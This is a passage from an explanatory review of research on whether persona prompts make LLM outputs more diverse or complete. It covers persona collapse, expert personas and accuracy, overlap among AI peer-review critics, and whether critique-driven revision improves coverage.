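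Changing the instructions can increase diversity more than changing the persona. On the alternative uses task, a prompt with an expert role and an explicit definition of a creative use reached a diversity of about 5.2, twice that of evolved personas with the ordinary prompt. Combining this prompt with evolved personas raised diversity to 6.1, but usefulness fell to 3.4.

Moon and colleagues proved that Coverage and Dispersion find the best possible five personas under their definitions, and that MCMC approaches equal shares in the long run. These guarantees concern only the distances between persona descriptions, not whether distant personas give distant answers. Evolution, which gave the best results, has no guarantee.

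More distant personas fairly clearly give more diverse responses, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Across 14 persona sets, the correlation between the distance among personas and the distance among responses was 0.40 for alternative uses, with a 90 per cent interval from −0.19 to 0.78, and 0.55 for Infinity-Chat. When the researchers replaced a Coverage set with a matching Dispersion set, the responses moved further apart in all 12 comparisons. The confidence intervals for the main results come from repeated runs with the same personas, so they don't show how a different random set of five personas would have performed.

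One of their controls shows how easily a change in wording can be mistaken for a change in content. When they gave the model nonsense personas, made-up words appeared in its answers, as in "shield from *nasnorn* rain". An unfamiliar word moves an answer's embedding far from the others even when the idea is just an umbrella, so they deleted such words before measuring.

### How detailed does a persona need to be?

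Adding detail to a persona probably makes little difference. *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting* (Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan, 2025) compared detailed personas with shortened versions, such as "a PR manager with insights into public relations strategy and press releases for influencers" cut to "a PR manager". The study used 100 creative-writing prompts and 100 personas, and mostly measured variety of wording.

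One measure was how much a program could compress the answers, since repetitive text compresses more. DeepSeek-V3's answers compressed by a factor of 2.36 without a persona, 2.30 with short personas and 2.27 with detailed ones. For Llama 3.3 70B, both kinds of persona lowered the factor from 2.77 to 2.71, but a simple word limit lowered it further, to 2.57. The measure closest to meaning, which compares answers using a language model's embeddings, hardly changed for either model.

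This looks like a change of tone and little else. But each set contained one answer to each of 100 different prompts, so the answers were already about different things and a persona had little room to add variety. Moon and colleagues compared answers to the same request, which is a fairer test of whether personas bring in different ideas.

Kambhatla and colleagues also found that a detailed task can override the persona. DeepSeek's answers to the same prompt with a short and a detailed persona had an average similarity of 0.79, and answers to longer prompts tended to be more similar (a correlation of 0.36). "Override" may be too strong for a correlation of that size, and long prompts also contain names and facts that every answer will repeat, which raises similarity by itself. But the result makes sense, because a prompt that specifies more of the content leaves less for a persona to change.

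### People working with ten AI personas

The variety that personas produce might survive when people use the ideas in their own work. Doshi and Hauser (2024) found that writers who saw story ideas GPT-4 had generated from one prompt wrote stories that people rated as more creative but that were more alike. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (Wan and Kalman, 2025) repeated the core of the experiment with ideas from ten personas.

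GPT-4o first wrote 300 three-sentence plots about adventures on other planets, 30 for each of ten personas. On a similarity scale where 100 means identical, pairs of plots from the same persona averaged 87.4, and pairs from different personas averaged 82.9. The average over all pairs works out to 83.4, compared with 91.0 for thirty plots written with the original study's prompt.

Some of that gap may come from differences in model and procedure rather than from personas. The plain plots came from GPT-4 in 30 separate runs. Each persona's plots came from GPT-4o, with a prompt that asked for 31 plots at once, so the model could avoid repeating itself. The difference between 87.4 and 82.9 is more reliable evidence, because the model and the procedure were the same.

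Some personas were much more distinctive than others. Carlos, a comedy lover from the Caribbean, stood out most, with characters who had to communicate with aliens through balloon animals. Elena, a North American entrepreneur who liked graphic novels, was the least distinctive. Wan and Kalman suggest that her background may be close to what the model writes by default.

They then had 97 people write short stories. A third had no help, a third could request one plot from the pool, and a third could request up to five. The stories written with help were no more alike than the others. On average, a story's similarity to the centre of its group was 90.6 without help, 90.1 with one plot and 90.2 with up to five. In one analysis, the one-plot stories were significantly more varied than those written without help, but in a more cautious analysis the difference was not significant (p = 0.10).

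This is encouraging but weak evidence that diverse personas prevent homogenisation. The experiment was small, with about a 55 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the observed size. It also had no group that received plots from a plain prompt, so the case for personas depends on comparing the results with those of a different experiment, which had different participants.

### Assigned aspects and different models

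A persona describes a speaker and leaves the model to work out what that speaker would raise. An instruction can instead name the content directly. In *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models write comments on YouTube videos. In some conditions, each prompt assigned an aspect of the discussion, such as technical comparisons in a phone review.

They compared a single model, a single model with aspects, a mix of models, and a mix of models with aspects. They drew on 35 models from nine providers and used up to about 15 per video. The ranking depended on the kind of diversity:

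- For meaning, human comments were the most diverse, followed by the two conditions with aspects, which were close to each other. The mix of models without aspects came next, and the single model last.
- For social style, such as emotion, humour and sarcasm, human comments again came first. The mix of models without aspects came second, ahead of both conditions with aspects.

So telling one model what to talk about varied the content more than using many models did, but using many models varied how it was expressed more. Adding models brought diminishing returns, and models from the same provider wrote more alike than models from different providers. Changing a single model's sampling settings, for example to make its choices more random, made little difference.

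The aspects came from clusters of the same human comments used as the reference, so the high coverage of the conditions with aspects is partly circular. In a further test on newer videos, a model proposed the aspects itself, and the gap between machine and human comments stayed about the same. Tripto and colleagues did not include personas in this comparison, so it gives only indirect evidence that aspects would work better than personas. Aspects do avoid the weak step of inferring the content from a description of a person.

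### Persona collapse

If five personas help, a thousand might seem to give a thousand points of view. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, found that they don't, and call the failure persona collapse. They gave eight models 1,144 personas, each with 26 attributes such as age, country, politics and hobbies. Each persona filled in a personality questionnaire of 44 statements, rated from 1 to 5. The researchers compared the answers with those of 2,058 people in the United States, using three measures:

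- Coverage starts from each real person's answers and draws a neighbourhood around them that reaches a fixed number of the nearest other people. It is the share of these neighbourhoods that contain at least one persona. This is a form of the coverage of a set, with people in place of a list of points.
- Uniformity shows whether the personas form clumps. It compares the distance from random points to the nearest persona with the distance from personas to their nearest neighbours. A value of 0.5 means a natural scatter, and values near 1 mean tight clusters.
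- Complexity estimates in how many independent ways the answers vary.

| Population | Coverage | Uniformity | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 |

No model matched people on all three measures. CoSER-Llama-8B, a model trained for role-play, gave the neutral answer "3" 84 per cent of the time. MiniMax-M2-Her gave the most complex answers, but they were mostly unlike any real person's, and it followed its assigned personas poorly. Increasing the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 barely improved coverage or complexity.

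Models that followed their personas closely, however, exaggerated them. In Qwen3-32B, personas with a high level of a trait differed from those with a low level by almost 14 standard deviations on average. Xiao and colleagues note that groups of people usually differ by less than half a standard deviation. The comparison is a little unfair because the researchers assigned the trait levels themselves, but the differences still look exaggerated.

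Of the personas' free-text introductions, 89 per cent included gender and 86 per cent included country, but only 30 per cent included age and 23 per cent social class. A long description may therefore have little more effect than a short one because the model uses only part of it.

Persona collapse is compatible with the gains Moon and colleagues measured, because five well-chosen personas can give more varied answers than no persona, even if a thousand give far fewer than a thousand viewpoints. The questionnaire also measures personality, which is quite different from research ideas, and the results varied by task. CoSER-Llama-8B gave very uniform answers to the questionnaire but some of the most varied answers to moral dilemmas. Most of the models were small, and none was a leading model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

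### Do expert personas make answers more accurate?

A persona gives a model no new knowledge, which should matter most for accuracy, a property of a single text. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open models on 27 tasks with known answers. A persona matched to the task, such as "expert in biology", improved accuracy or made no significant difference in 78 to 100 per cent of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert.

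In the best case, personas with expertise in a specific field, such as ancient history, improved Llama 3.1 70B's performance on 37 per cent of tasks and lowered it on none. When the expertise was very narrow, Gemma 2 27B did worse on 22 per cent of tasks and better on only half as many. Irrelevant details could lower performance by more than expertise raised it. Giving the model a name or a favourite colour lowered its performance by almost 30 percentage points in the worst case, which reflects the most harmful of the names and colours Luz de Araujo and colleagues tried.

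*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) found a more consistent loss of accuracy. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, accuracy fell from 71.6 per cent without a persona to 68.0 per cent with a very short expert persona and 66.3 per cent with a long one. In an example from a different test, a model without a persona correctly gave the chance of rolling at least 3 with two dice as 35 in 36. With a mathematician persona, it counted nine ways to roll less than 3, when there is only one.

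The same personas improved scores for writing and extracting information, where format and tone matter. Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona shifts a model toward following instructions and away from recalling facts. In models trained on long chains of reasoning, almost any persona raised scores for reasoning, coding and science, whether or not it matched the subject, so the extra text in the prompt seems to have helped more than the expertise. Both studies used models well behind the best of late 2026, so the exact losses may not apply to current models, but neither study gives a good reason to expect an expert persona to supply missing facts.

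### When the content changes

A persona can still affect which facts and methods a model includes. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's responses to real requests with and without the role the user had assigned. One user asked for Python code to predict sepsis in patients with brain or spinal injuries. Without a role, the model described a generic prediction pipeline. With the words "as a data scientist", it chose one method for handling rare cases and another for explaining predictions to doctors. It also warned that the fluids doctors usually give for sepsis can be dangerous after a brain injury.

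That is a change in content, and it was part of a wider pattern. An LLM judge scored the answers against checklists written from the request without the role, so its score for expert depth is similar to a measure of coverage. The depth score rose by 18 to 20 points on a 100-point scale for four Qwen models, by 11 for Gemini 3 Flash and by 8 for GPT-5.4. It barely changed for Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Llama 3.3 70B. The overall gain remained after the researchers adjusted for length.

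The personas also made all eight models 17 to 30 percentage points worse at following exact instructions, such as "respond in exactly 8 sentences". The longer, more specific answers tended to contain more unsupported details, most often statistics and the names of people or institutions. Ji and colleagues didn't check whether these details were false. Scores for factual correctness rose or fell depending on the judge, so the added depth doesn't show that the answers were more accurate.

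Together, the experiments suggest that a persona changes content when the request leaves the model a choice and the persona makes it likely to pick something it would otherwise rarely pick. A request such as "List unusual uses for a tin can" leaves many options open. A multiple-choice question has one right answer, so a persona can only help or hinder the model in finding it. When the brief is detailed, or the persona is close to the model's default, as Elena is, the persona will probably change mostly the tone.

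A developer can reasonably use several contrasting personas in separate calls to get more varied ideas across a set of texts. For a single text, a developer who already knows what the persona should contribute can ask for it directly. For example, the instruction "Ask whether anyone can measure the answer" specifies content that "You are a data analyst" only makes more likely.

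## Do critics with different personas find different problems?

A request to criticise a draft leaves a model many choices, so a persona should be able to change which problems it raises. But a further critic is only useful if it raises valid problems that the earlier critics missed. If Vₖ is the set of valid problems that critic k raises, then:

gain from critic k = number of problems in Vₖ that are not in V₁, V₂, … or Vₖ₋₁

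Suppose a theory critic raises 5 valid problems. A data critic then raises 6, but 2 repeat the theory critic's and 1 comes from a misreading, so it adds 3 new valid problems. Some of these may not be due to the persona, because a model's answers vary between runs. If a second run of the theory critic would have added 2 new valid problems, changing the persona added only 1 more.

This gain matters for the coverage of a single text, because a reviser with a longer list of valid problems has more chances to fill gaps. It does not directly affect diversity.

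### A precedent from software inspection

Software engineers tried the same idea with people in the 1990s. In perspective-based reading, each inspector of a requirements document takes a role, such as user, designer or tester, and does a task suited to that role. The tester, for example, works out test cases and notes where the document is too vague to write one. *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading* (Basili, Green and colleagues, 1996) reports a trial of the method with professional developers at NASA. Teams with assigned perspectives found significantly more of the defects than teams that read in their usual way.

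The perspectives may not have been the reason, since the method also gave every reader a structured task. Regnell, Runeson and Thelin (2000) tested this in *Are the Perspectives Really Different?*, with ten students in each of the three roles. The roles did not differ significantly in how many defects the students found or in which ones. The same doubt applies to AI critics, because a panel can do better than a single critic even if its members all find the same kinds of problems.

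### Reviewer personas and their verdicts

*ReviewerToo* (Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues, 2025) has the closest AI counterparts to theory, applied and data critics. It gave one model, gpt-oss-120b, a range of reviewer personas and had it review 1,963 papers submitted to ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. The theorist concentrates on formal arguments, the empiricist on experiments, the "pedagogical" reviewer on clear explanation and the pragmatist on practical impact. Other personas have a stance instead of a speciality, such as the "critical" reviewer, which leans towards rejection, and the "permissive" one, which leans towards acceptance.

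The table gives the share of accept-or-reject verdicts that matched the conference's decision. It also gives an Elo rating based on an LLM judge's pairwise comparisons of reviews.

| Reviewer | Correct verdicts | Rating of the review |
|---|---|---|
| Theorist | 71.9% | 1463 |
| Pedagogical | 70.3% | 1256 |
| Empiricist | 67.6% | 1558 |
| Default (neutral) | 70.6% | 1136 |
| Critical | 53.6% | 423 |
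| Permissive | 46.8% | 880 |
| All personas, combined | 81.8% | 1657 |
| Average human | 83.9% | 540 |

The three specialists were about as accurate as the neutral reviewer, but the judge preferred their reviews. The Elo formula implies that the empiricist's review should beat the neutral one about nine times in ten. The judge also rated the average human review far below most of the AI reviews, so it may reward the thorough, orderly style typical of models.

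The personas clearly differed in judgement. The critical and permissive reviewers agreed with the others about as often as chance would predict, or less. But their verdicts don't show whether they found different problems. Two reviewers can notice the same flaws and disagree about how much they matter, and a theorist and an empiricist might both reject a paper for unrelated reasons. Sahu and colleagues didn't count how many problems the personas shared. They also had every persona fill in the same headings, including novelty, soundness, experiments and presentation, which probably made the reviews more alike.

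Combining the personas raised accuracy to 81.8 per cent, about 10 percentage points above the best single persona. This result used a "metareviewer", an extra model call that reads all the reviews and a simulated reply from the paper's author, then discards claims it can't verify. A simple majority vote reached only 75.1 per cent, so much of the gain may come from the metareviewer. Sahu and colleagues also didn't compare the panel with an equally large panel of neutral reviewers, whose random errors would also partly cancel out.

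AI reviewers' verdicts vary a great deal even without personas. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) compared six AI reviewers on the same 150 papers. Four of them rated at least 80 per cent of the papers "weak accept" or higher, while the other two did so for no more than 17 per cent. The rank correlations between their ratings ranged from 0.15 to 0.66. Despite such differences in ratings, studies of the criticisms themselves suggest that models find similar problems.

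### Critics with separate tasks

An older system built on GPT-4, described in *MARG* (D'Arcy, Hope and colleagues, 2024), gives better evidence that specialised critics can find different problems. It divided the review of a paper among three groups of agents, one each for experiments, clarity and impact. Each group had an "expert" with its own method. The experiments expert designed the experiments it would expect to see, given the paper's claims, then compared them with the ones in the paper. In early trials without this expert, the system had difficulty identifying missing experiments. The clarity expert asked questions about the paper, and any that the other agents couldn't answer from the text became comments.

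D'Arcy and colleagues then took human reviews of 30 papers and checked how many of the reviewers' comments each system also made. A vague comment didn't count as a match for a specific one.

| System | Comments per paper | Human comments matched |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, one-line prompt | 19.7 | 7.4% |
| One agent, careful prompt | 11.6 | 10.6% |
| Several agents, careful prompt, no specialists | 8.5 | 8.5% |
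| Experiments group | 4.1 | 4.4% |
| Clarity group | 6.9 | 3.3% |
| Impact group | 8.8 | 8.9% |
| All three groups | 19.8 | 15.8% |

The shares for the three groups add up to 16.5 per cent, and together they matched 15.8 per cent, so they very rarely matched the same human comment. With shares this low, even three unrelated reviewers would seldom match the same comment. Three copies of the same reviewer would have matched the same comments, though, and the combined figure would have stayed close to 9 per cent.

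Adding agents without specialising them did not help, since several agents with the careful prompt matched fewer comments than one agent did. The three groups together wrote far more comments than the single agent with the careful prompt, which might have matched more if it had written 20. The agent with the one-line prompt wrote 20 but matched less than half as many as the three groups, largely because its comments were generic.

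These specialists had separate tasks, which a persona alone does not provide. Perspective-based reading likewise gave the tester a task as well as a title.

*Collective Critics for Creative Story Generation* (Bae and Kim, 2024) comes closer to testing the persona alone. Three critics comment on a story plan, each with its own criterion (an original theme, an unusual structure or an unusual ending) and a persona chosen to suit the story. A "leader" picks the best comment, and the system uses it to revise the plan. Bae and Kim had GPT-4 compare 100 pairs of plans, each with one plan made using personas and one made without them. The plans made with personas did better on every measure, including creativity and coherence.

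In one set of hand-picked examples, critics with personas made more specific comments that overlapped less. Without personas, two of the three critics proposed telling the story from several characters' perspectives, and the third wanted a parallel universe that had little to do with the plot. With personas, one critic asked how the ethical problems of the characters' research would affect society, and another asked about a character's personal tie to a kidnapping victim. GPT-4 judged only the revised plans, not the criticisms, so the experiment doesn't show how often personas led to different criticisms.

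### How much AI critics overlap

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, compared criticisms one by one. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The three models had the same instructions, could read the papers' supplementary files and code, and could raise at most five criticisms each.

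Kim and colleagues treated two criticisms as the same if they had the same target and made the same objection. If one reviewer wants error bars on a figure and another wants different colours, they share a target but not a criticism. An LLM judge compared 65,704 pairs of criticisms, each pair from two reviewers of the same paper, and the researchers adjusted the totals for its known error rates. The two criticisms were the same in:

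- 20.9 per cent of pairs from two AI reviewers
- 5.1 per cent of pairs from an AI reviewer and a human
- 3.4 per cent of pairs from two humans

The sixfold gap between AI and human reviewers is partly due to the length of their lists. When two reviewers raise the same 4 problems, 4 of the 16 pairs of criticisms match (25 per cent), but when they raise the same 9 problems, only 9 of 81 pairs match (11 per cent). The AI reviews contained about 4 criticisms on average and the human ones about 9, so the AI reviewers would have had a higher match rate even if they repeated each other no more than the humans did.

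Another of their measures avoids most of this difficulty. One AI reviewer raised 26.9 per cent of the human reviewers' criticisms, and three together raised 46.3 per cent. If the three had found problems independently, each at the 26.9 per cent rate, they would have raised about 61 per cent (1 − 0.731³). The second and third AI reviewers therefore repeated many criticisms but still added many new ones. Some overlap is normal, because every reviewer tends to notice the obvious problems.

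Kim and colleagues used three different models as reviewers, without contrasting personas. Adding personas might have reduced the overlap, but running three personas on one model could increase it, because they would share the same training. The study did not test either setup.

*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) also found that AI reviews are more alike than human ones. For 60 ICLR papers, the average embedding similarity between two reviews of the same paper was 0.88 for AI reviews and 0.81 for human reviews. Between reviews of different papers, it was 0.65 for GPT-5.1, 0.55 for Claude and 0.47 for people. *Do AI Reviewers Converge?* (Hou and colleagues, 2026) also found that AI-written reviews are more similar to one another than human ones.

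Embeddings mix wording with content, so shared phrasing may account for some of this. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7 per cent of the papers, while the most common phrase in the human reviews appeared for fewer than 1 per cent. The difference within papers grew when Baumann and colleagues kept only the weaknesses and questions, so it didn't come from the summaries. A question that could be asked about any paper is also a weak criticism, because it lengthens the list without identifying a particular problem.

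Critics may find a wider range of problems when they read different literature than when they are given different personas. *ScholarPeer* (2026) describes a multi-agent reviewer that searches the literature before it comments. It scored 0.31 for diversity, compared with 0.43 for human committees, at most 0.25 for other prompted systems, and about 0.01 to 0.02 for models fine-tuned to write reviews. The paper's hypothesis is that the reviewer follows slightly different literature and asks different questions in each run. This fits the design of some other multi-agent reviewers, which give each role its own sources.

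### Overlap in real peer review

Many human reviewers now use AI, so real peer review is a large but messy test. In *Twice-Told Critiques*, Gusev (2026) used GPT-6 Luna to list the problems raised in hundreds of thousands of published reviews and group those that matched. His main measure is critique overlap, the number of problems two reviewers share divided by the number in the shorter list. The table compares reviews from the same stage of the review process for the 2026 and 2027 ICLR conferences.

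| | ICLR 2026 | ICLR 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Critique overlap | 12.0% | 21.3% |
| Problems per review | 7.2 | 7.3 |
| Different problems in three reviews | 19.9 | 19.0 |
| New problems from a third review | 6.12 | 5.46 |

Two reviewers of the same paper shared 0.6 problems on average in 2026 and 1.1 in 2027. The overlap almost doubled, but it was still a small part of a list of seven, and the gain from a third reviewer fell by only 11 per cent. The last row is more useful for deciding whether to add a critic, and in 2027 a third reviewer still mostly raised new problems. Some of those problems may not be valid, since Gusev counted every criticism, right or wrong.

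He also ran a detector of AI-written text on the reviews. It flagged 45 per cent of the ICLR reviews for 2026 and 63 per cent for 2027. When a paper had both flagged and unflagged reviews, two flagged reviews overlapped more than two unflagged ones, by 3.0 percentage points in 2024 and 2025 and 4.5 points in 2026 and 2027. Comparing reviews of the same paper matters because some papers have obvious faults that everyone mentions.

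These results don't prove that AI caused the rise. Overlap between unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8 to 14.5 per cent. If overlap had risen by that much across all pairs of reviews, the total increase would have been 3.7 points instead of 9.3. Some of those reviewers may have taken ideas from a model and put them in their own words, which no text detector could identify, but there could be other causes. For instance, ICLR changed "weaknesses" to "critical weaknesses" in its 2027 review form, which may have steered reviewers towards the same major faults.

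The gap between flagged and unflagged reviews may partly reflect which reviewers choose to use AI. They may be busier or know less about the topic, and might have stuck to obvious points anyway. A flag also doesn't show how a reviewer used AI, since the detector flagged 39.5 per cent of human-written reviews that a model had only polished.

Gusev ruled out two simpler explanations for the rise in overlap. Having a model rewrite pairs of older human reviews raised their overlap by only about 1 point, so the rise isn't mainly due to reviews in a model's style being easier to match. Among reviews from before ChatGPT, those with high detector scores overlapped no more than the others, so the detector isn't just picking out reviewers who have always raised common problems. AI use probably accounts for some of the rise, but nobody can yet say how much.

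The 2023 ICLR review form had a separate field for clarity, quality, novelty and reproducibility. When he deleted that field from the reviews, their overlap fell by 1.1 points, compared with 0.2 points when he deleted a different field from the 2024 reviews. Shared headings therefore seem to produce shared criticisms, which is a reason not to give every persona the same form. His data also show that critique overlap almost doubled between 2026 and 2027 while the embedding similarity of whole reviews barely changed, so embedding results such as those of Baumann and colleagues are a poor guide to how many problems two reviews share.

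### What AI critics over-emphasise and neglect

Adding more AI critics does not help cover a topic that they all neglect. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had 12 models review 898 machine-learning papers and grouped the listed weaknesses by topic. Nearly all the models devoted a smaller share of their criticisms to clarity than human reviewers did. The difference was 15 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 20 for GPT-5-mini. Several models devoted a larger share to reproducibility than the human reviewers did, by as much as 13 points. The models were closer to human reviewers in the strengths they listed than in the weaknesses.

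Real reviews have moved in the same direction. Gusev reports that between 2020–2022 and 2027, criticisms about clarity fell from 24 to 10 per cent of all criticisms at ICLR, and complaints about typos fell from 6 to 1 per cent. Requests for a wider range of experiments rose from 13 to 18 per cent, and requests for better statistics rose from 2 to 7 per cent. Complaints about writing may also have fallen because authors use AI to polish their papers.

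D'Arcy and colleagues suggest that one possible reason critics neglect clarity is that a model reads the whole document at once, so it may have no trouble with a term used before it is defined, which would confuse a person. If so, telling a critic to be a confused newcomer may not be enough. Their clarity group matched the fewest human comments of the three groups, although some of its difficulty came from garbled equations and missing figures in the text it received.

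The scientists who worked with Kim and colleagues complained most often that AI reviewers didn't know what is normal in a field. One reviewer, running on GPT-5.2, criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis. An expert replied that the laboratory, CERN, keeps this material internally and doesn't expect authors to share it. The scientists also often complained that a reviewer called something missing when the paper contained it. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 claimed that an air-quality study had ignored a known bias, although the study included a procedure to correct it.

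The same experts praised the AI reviewers for checking statistics and reading source code, which human reviewers seldom have time to do. A second critic focused on statistics would therefore probably repeat the first. A critic focused on clarity would cover a neglected topic, if it can judge clarity well. A persona such as "You are a particle physicist" might help with a field's customs, but only those the model has already learned.

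### What humans and AI find together

People and AI reviewers find noticeably different problems, so together they cover more than either does alone. In the study by Kim and colleagues, 26 per cent of the AI reviewers' criticisms had no counterpart in any human review of the same paper. The experts judged 82 per cent of these new criticisms to be correct, about the same share as for the other AI criticisms, and 48 per cent to be correct, significant and well supported. The three AI reviewers wrote about 13 criticisms per paper, so roughly three were new and one or two of those met all three standards. The number of distinct new problems may be smaller, because the AI reviewers often repeated one another.

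The three AI reviewers missed more than half of the human criticisms, but they raised 59 per cent of those that met all three standards. They also commented on 83 per cent of the parts of a paper that people had criticised, though often with a different objection. Three AI reviewers used in place of three human ones would therefore comment on most of the same parts but miss about half of the human criticisms.

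Human reviewers miss flaws too, so their reviews are an incomplete reference list. *PRISM* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) instead merged the flaws that human and AI reviewers found in 600 papers, after an LLM judge discarded the invalid ones. Human reviewers found 31 per cent of the critical flaws on the merged list, and the AI system DeepReview found 35 per cent. Both shares would be lower on a complete list, since this one contains only flaws that at least one reviewer noticed. A typical review therefore misses about two-thirds of the known critical flaws, which leaves plenty of room for another critic to help.

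Asking the same critic for a longer list may also uncover more problems, and may take less compute than adding personas. Kim and colleagues also built an automatic benchmark from the human criticisms that met all their standards. GPT-5.4 raised 27 per cent of these criticisms when it could list up to 5 problems, and 42 per cent when it could list up to 15. The benchmark's LLM judge accepted about 94 per cent of the model's criticisms with the lower limit and 95 per cent with the higher one. A fair test of a persona panel would compare it with one critic that can list as many problems as the whole panel.

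## Does criticism from several perspectives make a single text more complete?

A critic can find a real gap and still leave the text no more complete, because the reviser may ignore the comment, or act on it and delete something else. For one critique round:

change in coverage = (points added − points lost) ÷ (all points on the list)

Suppose a draft contains 12 of 20 points. A critic names one missing point, and the reviser adds it but cuts two others to make room. Coverage falls from 60 to 55 per cent, even though the reviser did what the critic asked.

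Many studies of AI reviewers evaluate the criticism but not the revised text. Wu (2026), in *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?*, ran panels of reviewer personas on 20 computer architecture papers and found that the personas raised a significant fraction of the problems that human reviewers had raised. Their comments were clearly useful, but the overlap with human reviews doesn't show that revisions based on them would have made the drafts more complete.

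### Comments that name a missing point

The biggest gains come from comments that state exactly what the text lacks. In *RefineBench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this on 1,000 problems, including law exam questions, essays and maths, each with a checklist of about ten items. When they only asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to improve its answers, its score rose by 1.8 percentage points over five turns. When they told models which checklist items their answers had failed, most large models scored above 90 per cent by the fifth turn. Claude Opus 4.1 reached 98.4 per cent, a gain of almost 80 percentage points.

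Strong models could therefore make the changes but mostly couldn't work out which were needed. The comments came from the same checklist used for scoring, so these results show what a critic could achieve if it already knew what was on it.

Longer texts are harder to revise without losing content. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. An LLM judge graded each report against a list of criteria for its question, with half marks for partial coverage. A simulated user then pointed out one criterion the report had missed. The agents fixed that gap more than 90 per cent of the time, but on average, 31 per cent of the criteria a report had already covered lost some or all of their marks. Four of the five agents had lower coverage after revising on all three sets of questions, by as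 much as 11.5 points.

Naming several missing criteria at once gave higher coverage for all five agents. They fixed most of the gaps however many there were, and they damaged less of the existing text. This favours collecting several critics' comments and revising once, since each extra rewrite risks losing content.

By contrast, when the simulated user asked for changes to presentation, such as bullet points or clearer sections, coverage fell for every agent, by between 1.0 and 16.2 points. Requests for clarity prompt the reviser to rewrite the text without giving it new points to include.

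### Why critics miss omissions

If a critic helps by naming the missing point, it first has to notice that the point is missing, and language models are bad at this. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied AI systems that write a doctor's notes from the transcript of a consultation. They made pairs of notes that differed in one fact and measured how often an LLM judge gave the flawed note the lower score (0.5 is chance). Across eight designs, the judges' accuracy was between 0.79 and 0.94 when the flawed note contained an added or altered fact, but between 0.50 and 0.63 when it left a fact out.

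Rewording the judge's prompt or taking a vote among several judgements did not make omissions reliably detectable. Telling the model to list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note did help. Fox and colleagues argue that an omission leaves no text to point at, so asking "is anything missing?" gives the model nothing to check. Even so, their more sensitive version flagged only 36.9 per cent of the notes with omissions, and it also flagged 6.2 per cent of the complete ones.

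*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in models that review lists of acceptable answers. The models detected planted wrong entries six to seven times as often as planted omissions. A review that only challenges what a text already says will therefore remove errors but leave gaps. Most of these tests used models without step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning helped models write complete lists when a short rule defined the right answers, but no such rule defines everything a report on heat in cities should contain.

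Perspectives may be more useful when each critic has a specific check to apply. The data critic in the heat example had to ask whether anyone could measure the answer to each research question, which made questions with no measurable outcome easy to identify. Several critics with different checks can catch more omissions than one critic who asks whether the list is complete. But a prompt such as "You are a data analyst" helps only if it leads the model to think of the right checks.

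The checks can also come from documents outside the draft. In Fujimura's experiment, a separate reviewer read the draft papers together with the research agents' plans and records. In one run, it found that the abstract led with the largest of four estimates and left out planned conditions that had given different results. Someone who read only the abstract would have had no reason to ask about those conditions.

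### Perspectives before and after the draft

*Assisting in Writing Wikipedia-like Articles From Scratch with Large Language Models* (Shao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes STORM, an influential early system that uses perspectives to gather material before writing. STORM first reads the tables of contents of Wikipedia articles on related topics. A model uses these to propose five perspectives, and the system adds a sixth that covers basic facts. Each persona then questions a simulated expert for up to five rounds, and the expert answers from web searches. For an article about the opening ceremony of the 2022 Winter Olympics, an event planner might ask about transport and budgets. The model uses the conversations to write an outline and then the article.

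Shao and colleagues compared the outlines with the headings of human-written Wikipedia articles. Heading recall measures how closely the outline matches those headings in meaning, and name recall is the share of the people, places and other named things in them that the outline includes. They also tested a version without perspectives and one that asked all its questions at once instead of holding a conversation. The total number of questions was the same each time. These are the results when GPT-4 wrote the outlines:

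| Version | Heading recall | Name recall | Different sources found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 92.7% | 45.9% | 99.8 |
| Without perspectives | 92.4% | 42.7% | 54.4 |
| Without conversation | 88.8% | 39.3% | 39.6 |

The perspectives nearly doubled the number of sources but added only 0.3 points to heading recall and 3.2 to name recall. They seem to have helped mainly by widening the search. The conversation mattered more for the outline, because each question could build on the previous answer. Ten experienced Wikipedia editors rated the finished articles for coverage. STORM averaged 4.00 out of 7, compared with 3.58 for a simpler system that also searched the web, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.084).

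*WikiREVIEW* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still asks questions before writing and adds criticism afterwards. Three critics read each chapter of the finished draft, one for content, one for Wikipedia style and one for credibility. The content critic scores the chapter for completeness, relevance and neutrality. For example, it may suggest adding key facts and details if completeness scores 4.1 out of 5, but it recommends no change if relevance scores 4.7. A model edits the chapter accordingly, then checks the flow of the whole article and adds transitions and a summary.

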